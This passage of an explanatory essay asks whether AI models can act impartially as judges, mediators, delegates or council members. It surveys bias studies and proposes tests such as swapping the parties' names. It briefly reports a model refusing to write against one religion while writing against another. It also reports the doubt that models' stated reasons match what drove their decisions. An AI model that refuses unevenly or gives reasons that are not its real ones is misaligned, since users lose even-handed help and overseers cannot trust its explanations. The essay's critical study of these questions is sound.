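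Other researchers give a model the same task for opposing sides, such as writing a persuasive essay for each party's health policy, and compare the results. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66% (all 2025 models). *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and reported much lower scores. The best of seven leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast (2025), scored 47% for treating both sides in the same tone, and GPT-5.5 (2026) scored 38%. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines or movements.

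The difference probably comes more from the standards than from the models. Anthropic's test compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two replies, while Phan and colleagues look for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to one side only. Anthropic acknowledges that fewer models would pass if a test compared more features. Phan and colleagues also report a score called Helpfulness Consistency, but it averages how helpful the replies are, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score the same as one that half-helped both.

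Both tests used models as graders. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This is good evidence that the graders are consistent, but two graders with the same bias would also agree.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate models' answers to questions about those issues. The approval scale runs from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), with 0.5 as neutral. The table gives the averages over 20 issues.

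| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 (2025) | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives when they answered without special instructions. Grok pleased both sides about equally, but only because liberals liked it less than they liked the other models. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to write a paragraph for each side, both sides approved about equally and fairly strongly. An arbiter can't use this solution, because the two-sided answers didn't decide anything and a ruling usually goes against one side.

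A participant that tends to favour one side isn't necessarily partial. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had nine models respond to 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most of the models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians and oppose those of Russia's ruling party. This could be favouritism, or the models may have found one side's claims better founded. An impartial judge would also rule more often for the side with the better case. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter can swap the parties' names in otherwise identical cases and see whether the models still favour the same party.

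### Moral and legal leanings

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, models from 2023 and 2024, with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people and more inclined to favour doing nothing. In their second study, with 490 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A council that asked such a model whether to demolish a building, and then whether to leave it standing, might get "no" both times.

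Newer models have moral leanings too, but not all in the same direction. Phan and colleagues inferred how Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, traded off the lives of different groups. Its choices implied that it valued the lives of every non-white racial group below those of white people, though the values came much closer to equal after the researchers trained it to treat opposing political topics alike. By contrast, in 50,400 trials on nine models, Xu, Zhu and Yan found that open models favoured marginalised groups more strongly than closed ones did. The direction may depend on the model or on how the researcher asks. These experiments used invented dilemmas, so they don't show how strongly such leanings would affect a council's ruling on a real application.

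A model can also lean towards one theory of law. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* argues that choosing a language model is now an exercise of legal judgement. If models differ on this question, the official who chooses one may partly decide later cases, even if no one in court can sway the model.

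### Mercy and equal treatment

Even a model with no lean could be wrong to ignore a hardship story. Suppose a housing association evicts tenants who owe more than two months' rent, because only 40% of them would ever repay it. Illness caused the debt for 30% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't. For a tenant who fell behind through illness, the odds of repayment rise from 2 to 3 to

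(2/3) × (30%/10%) = 2 to 1,

a probability of 67%. A rule that counts only the months owed ignores this information. An official who felt sorry for sick tenants and let them stay would serve the association's purpose better, even without being able to explain why.

Posner and Saran suggest that experienced judges depart from strict law because they know when it would produce an injustice, and that these departures may be a strength. Law students rule much as models do, and in his 2026 lecture, reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

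The comparison with students is weak evidence for this view. It shows that judges decide differently from students, but experience can teach bad habits as well as wisdom. The war crimes appeal also depended on a legal question, which a defendant's likeability doesn't help to answer. Mercy has a clearer place in sentencing. Posner and Saran say that whether the model was a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what law is.

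The case for strict rules is that people don't sympathize equally with everyone. A tenant who writes well, or who reminds the official of a friend, may get more sympathy than another with the same illness. An article in The Nation (2026) describes how American courts treat Black people, women and the poor unequally, though its author doubts that AI is the solution. Appeals to sympathy can also lose their value as evidence once people know that such appeals work. If tenants who would never repay claimed illness as often as those who would, the claim wouldn't help the official predict repayment.

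The association could keep the useful information by writing it into the rule, for example by giving tenants with a medical certificate three more months to pay. The illness would then count however well the letter was written, and a model that follows rules closely could apply the exception. But no rule covers every hardship, and Katz and Zamir's models were poor at balancing a rule against a just outcome. It would be safer to have a person decide the cases the rule doesn't cover and record the reasons, so that the association can improve the rule.

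### Openness to reasons

A committee member has to listen to colleagues as well as decide. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), the philosopher Joshua Cohen describes an ideal in which equals exchange reasons and only the better argument has any force, an idea he takes from Jürgen Habermas. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson add in *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004) that a decision should be binding for now but open to challenge.

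To meet this standard, members must be selective about what persuades them. A member who never moves can't meet it, because no reason that colleagues offer can affect the vote. Neither can a member who gives in to everybody, because insistence then works as well as argument.

Cohen's condition of equality also requires that participants' power and resources not determine whether others take their reasons seriously. A highly selective model could still accept a sound argument from an engineer and dismiss the same argument from a resident. To test for this, an experimenter could give the model the same argument attributed to speakers with different names and ranks. The argument should contain all the relevant evidence, so that a speaker's expertise adds nothing.

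Deliberation also depends on members giving their real reasons. Posner doubts that models can, because the reasons they state may not be what produced their decisions. Colleagues could then refute every stated reason without changing the vote. Posner sees a similar gap between how human judges reach decisions and how they justify them, so models and judges may differ only in degree. A council can partly check a model's reasons by changing the relevant facts. If the model's stated reason for rejecting a phone mast is the mast's height, the council can test this by submitting the same application with a shorter mast.

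Some decisions need little deliberation. A member that is hard to persuade is useful for adding up points under a fixed scheme, and the council can provide openness by allowing appeals, in which the model reassesses the case with any new evidence. That would satisfy much of Gutmann and Thompson's demand, even if nothing said during the meeting persuaded the model. This arrangement wouldn't suit a decision about which scheme to adopt, because the council would need members who can learn from each other's reasons.

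### Who answers for the decision

People who lose a case may accept the result partly because those who decided it have to explain themselves, can lose office and live under the same rules. A model doesn't live near the phone mast and has no career to lose. King's E-Lab's *‘Judement is Turned Backwards and Justice Standeth Afar Off’* describes judicial legitimacy as founded on the belief that only living people can grasp morality and empathy. That belief could weaken as people get used to AI systems, but they would still need somebody to hold responsible for a bad ruling.

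Whether a decision-maker should share the consequences of a decision depends on the institution. Council members usually live with what they decide, which gives them a reason to take care, whereas courts bar judges from cases in which they have a stake. A model's lack of a personal stake is therefore an advantage if it serves as a judge and a drawback if it serves on a council, although the model's owner may well have a stake.

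One reply is to let a model advise while a person decides and is responsible for the result. Judges already use models in this way. Lord Justice Colin Birss of the British Court of Appeal said publicly in 2023 that he had used generative AI to help draft opinions (Avery, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet* compares such tools to law clerks, whose views judges often seek before sentencing.

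Advice from a biased model can still reduce error. Suppose the official in the compensation example moves 40% of the way towards the model's figure. If their errors are independent, the bias is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, and

error = 3.2² + 0.6² × 36 + 0.4² × 1 ≈ 23.4,

which is lower than the official's 40 or the model's 26. But the official's bias has risen from 2 to 3.2. If every official in the country took the same advice, they would all share that extra bias and averaging their awards would no longer remove it. An official who had stopped questioning the model would simply pass on its bias of 5.

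Even a tie-breaking vote can matter often. If ten members vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either option, they tie about 25% of the time, and a model with a steady lean might settle all of those ties the same way. Posner objects to giving models the close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." If the arguments are balanced, a coin would be fairer than a leaning model, since nobody can persuade it and it favours no one. But a coin ignores the merits, so it would be a bad judge in any other case.

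Mediation carries less risk because the parties can refuse what the mediator proposes. But a tenant who faces eviction if the talks fail may have no real chance to refuse, and may accept a slanted proposal.

### What each role requires

A judge has to disregard what shouldn't count, respond to what should, and favour neither party. A council considering a model for this role should test it with irrelevant cues, valid corrections and cases with the parties swapped. The tests should use the kind of case the council handles and the same app or interface it will use. The council also needs a named person who can explain and reverse rulings, and who decides cases where the rules leave room for mercy.

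A mediator has to understand feelings that a judge might rightly ignore. If a neighbour won't move a fence because her late husband built it, a mediator who disregards this will propose terms she can't accept. Stray and colleagues draw on mediation practice for the view that neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust, and note that mediators with close ties to a conflict sometimes succeed. Anyone testing an AI mediator should therefore ask each party separately whether the draft expressed their concerns, and check whether a party gets better terms just by sounding angrier.

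A delegate works for one person and so isn't impartial. It should resist the other side's flattery and bluffs, but accept its user's change of mind even when the user gives no reason. A useful test would have the user and an opponent ask for the same concession. The delegate should agree when the user asks, but when the opponent asks, it should agree only if the deal serves the user's aims. A loyal delegate should also correct a user who has the facts wrong.

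A voting member needs to be selective about what persuades it, give the same reason equal weight whoever offers it, and have different weaknesses from the other members. It also needs a right to vote, which good test results can't give it. Citizens vote because they live under the decisions, and councillors vote because citizens elected them. Nobody loses that right by being easy to persuade, so it is hard to see why a model should gain it by resisting persuasion. A council that values a model's judgement can ask it for a written opinion without giving it a vote.
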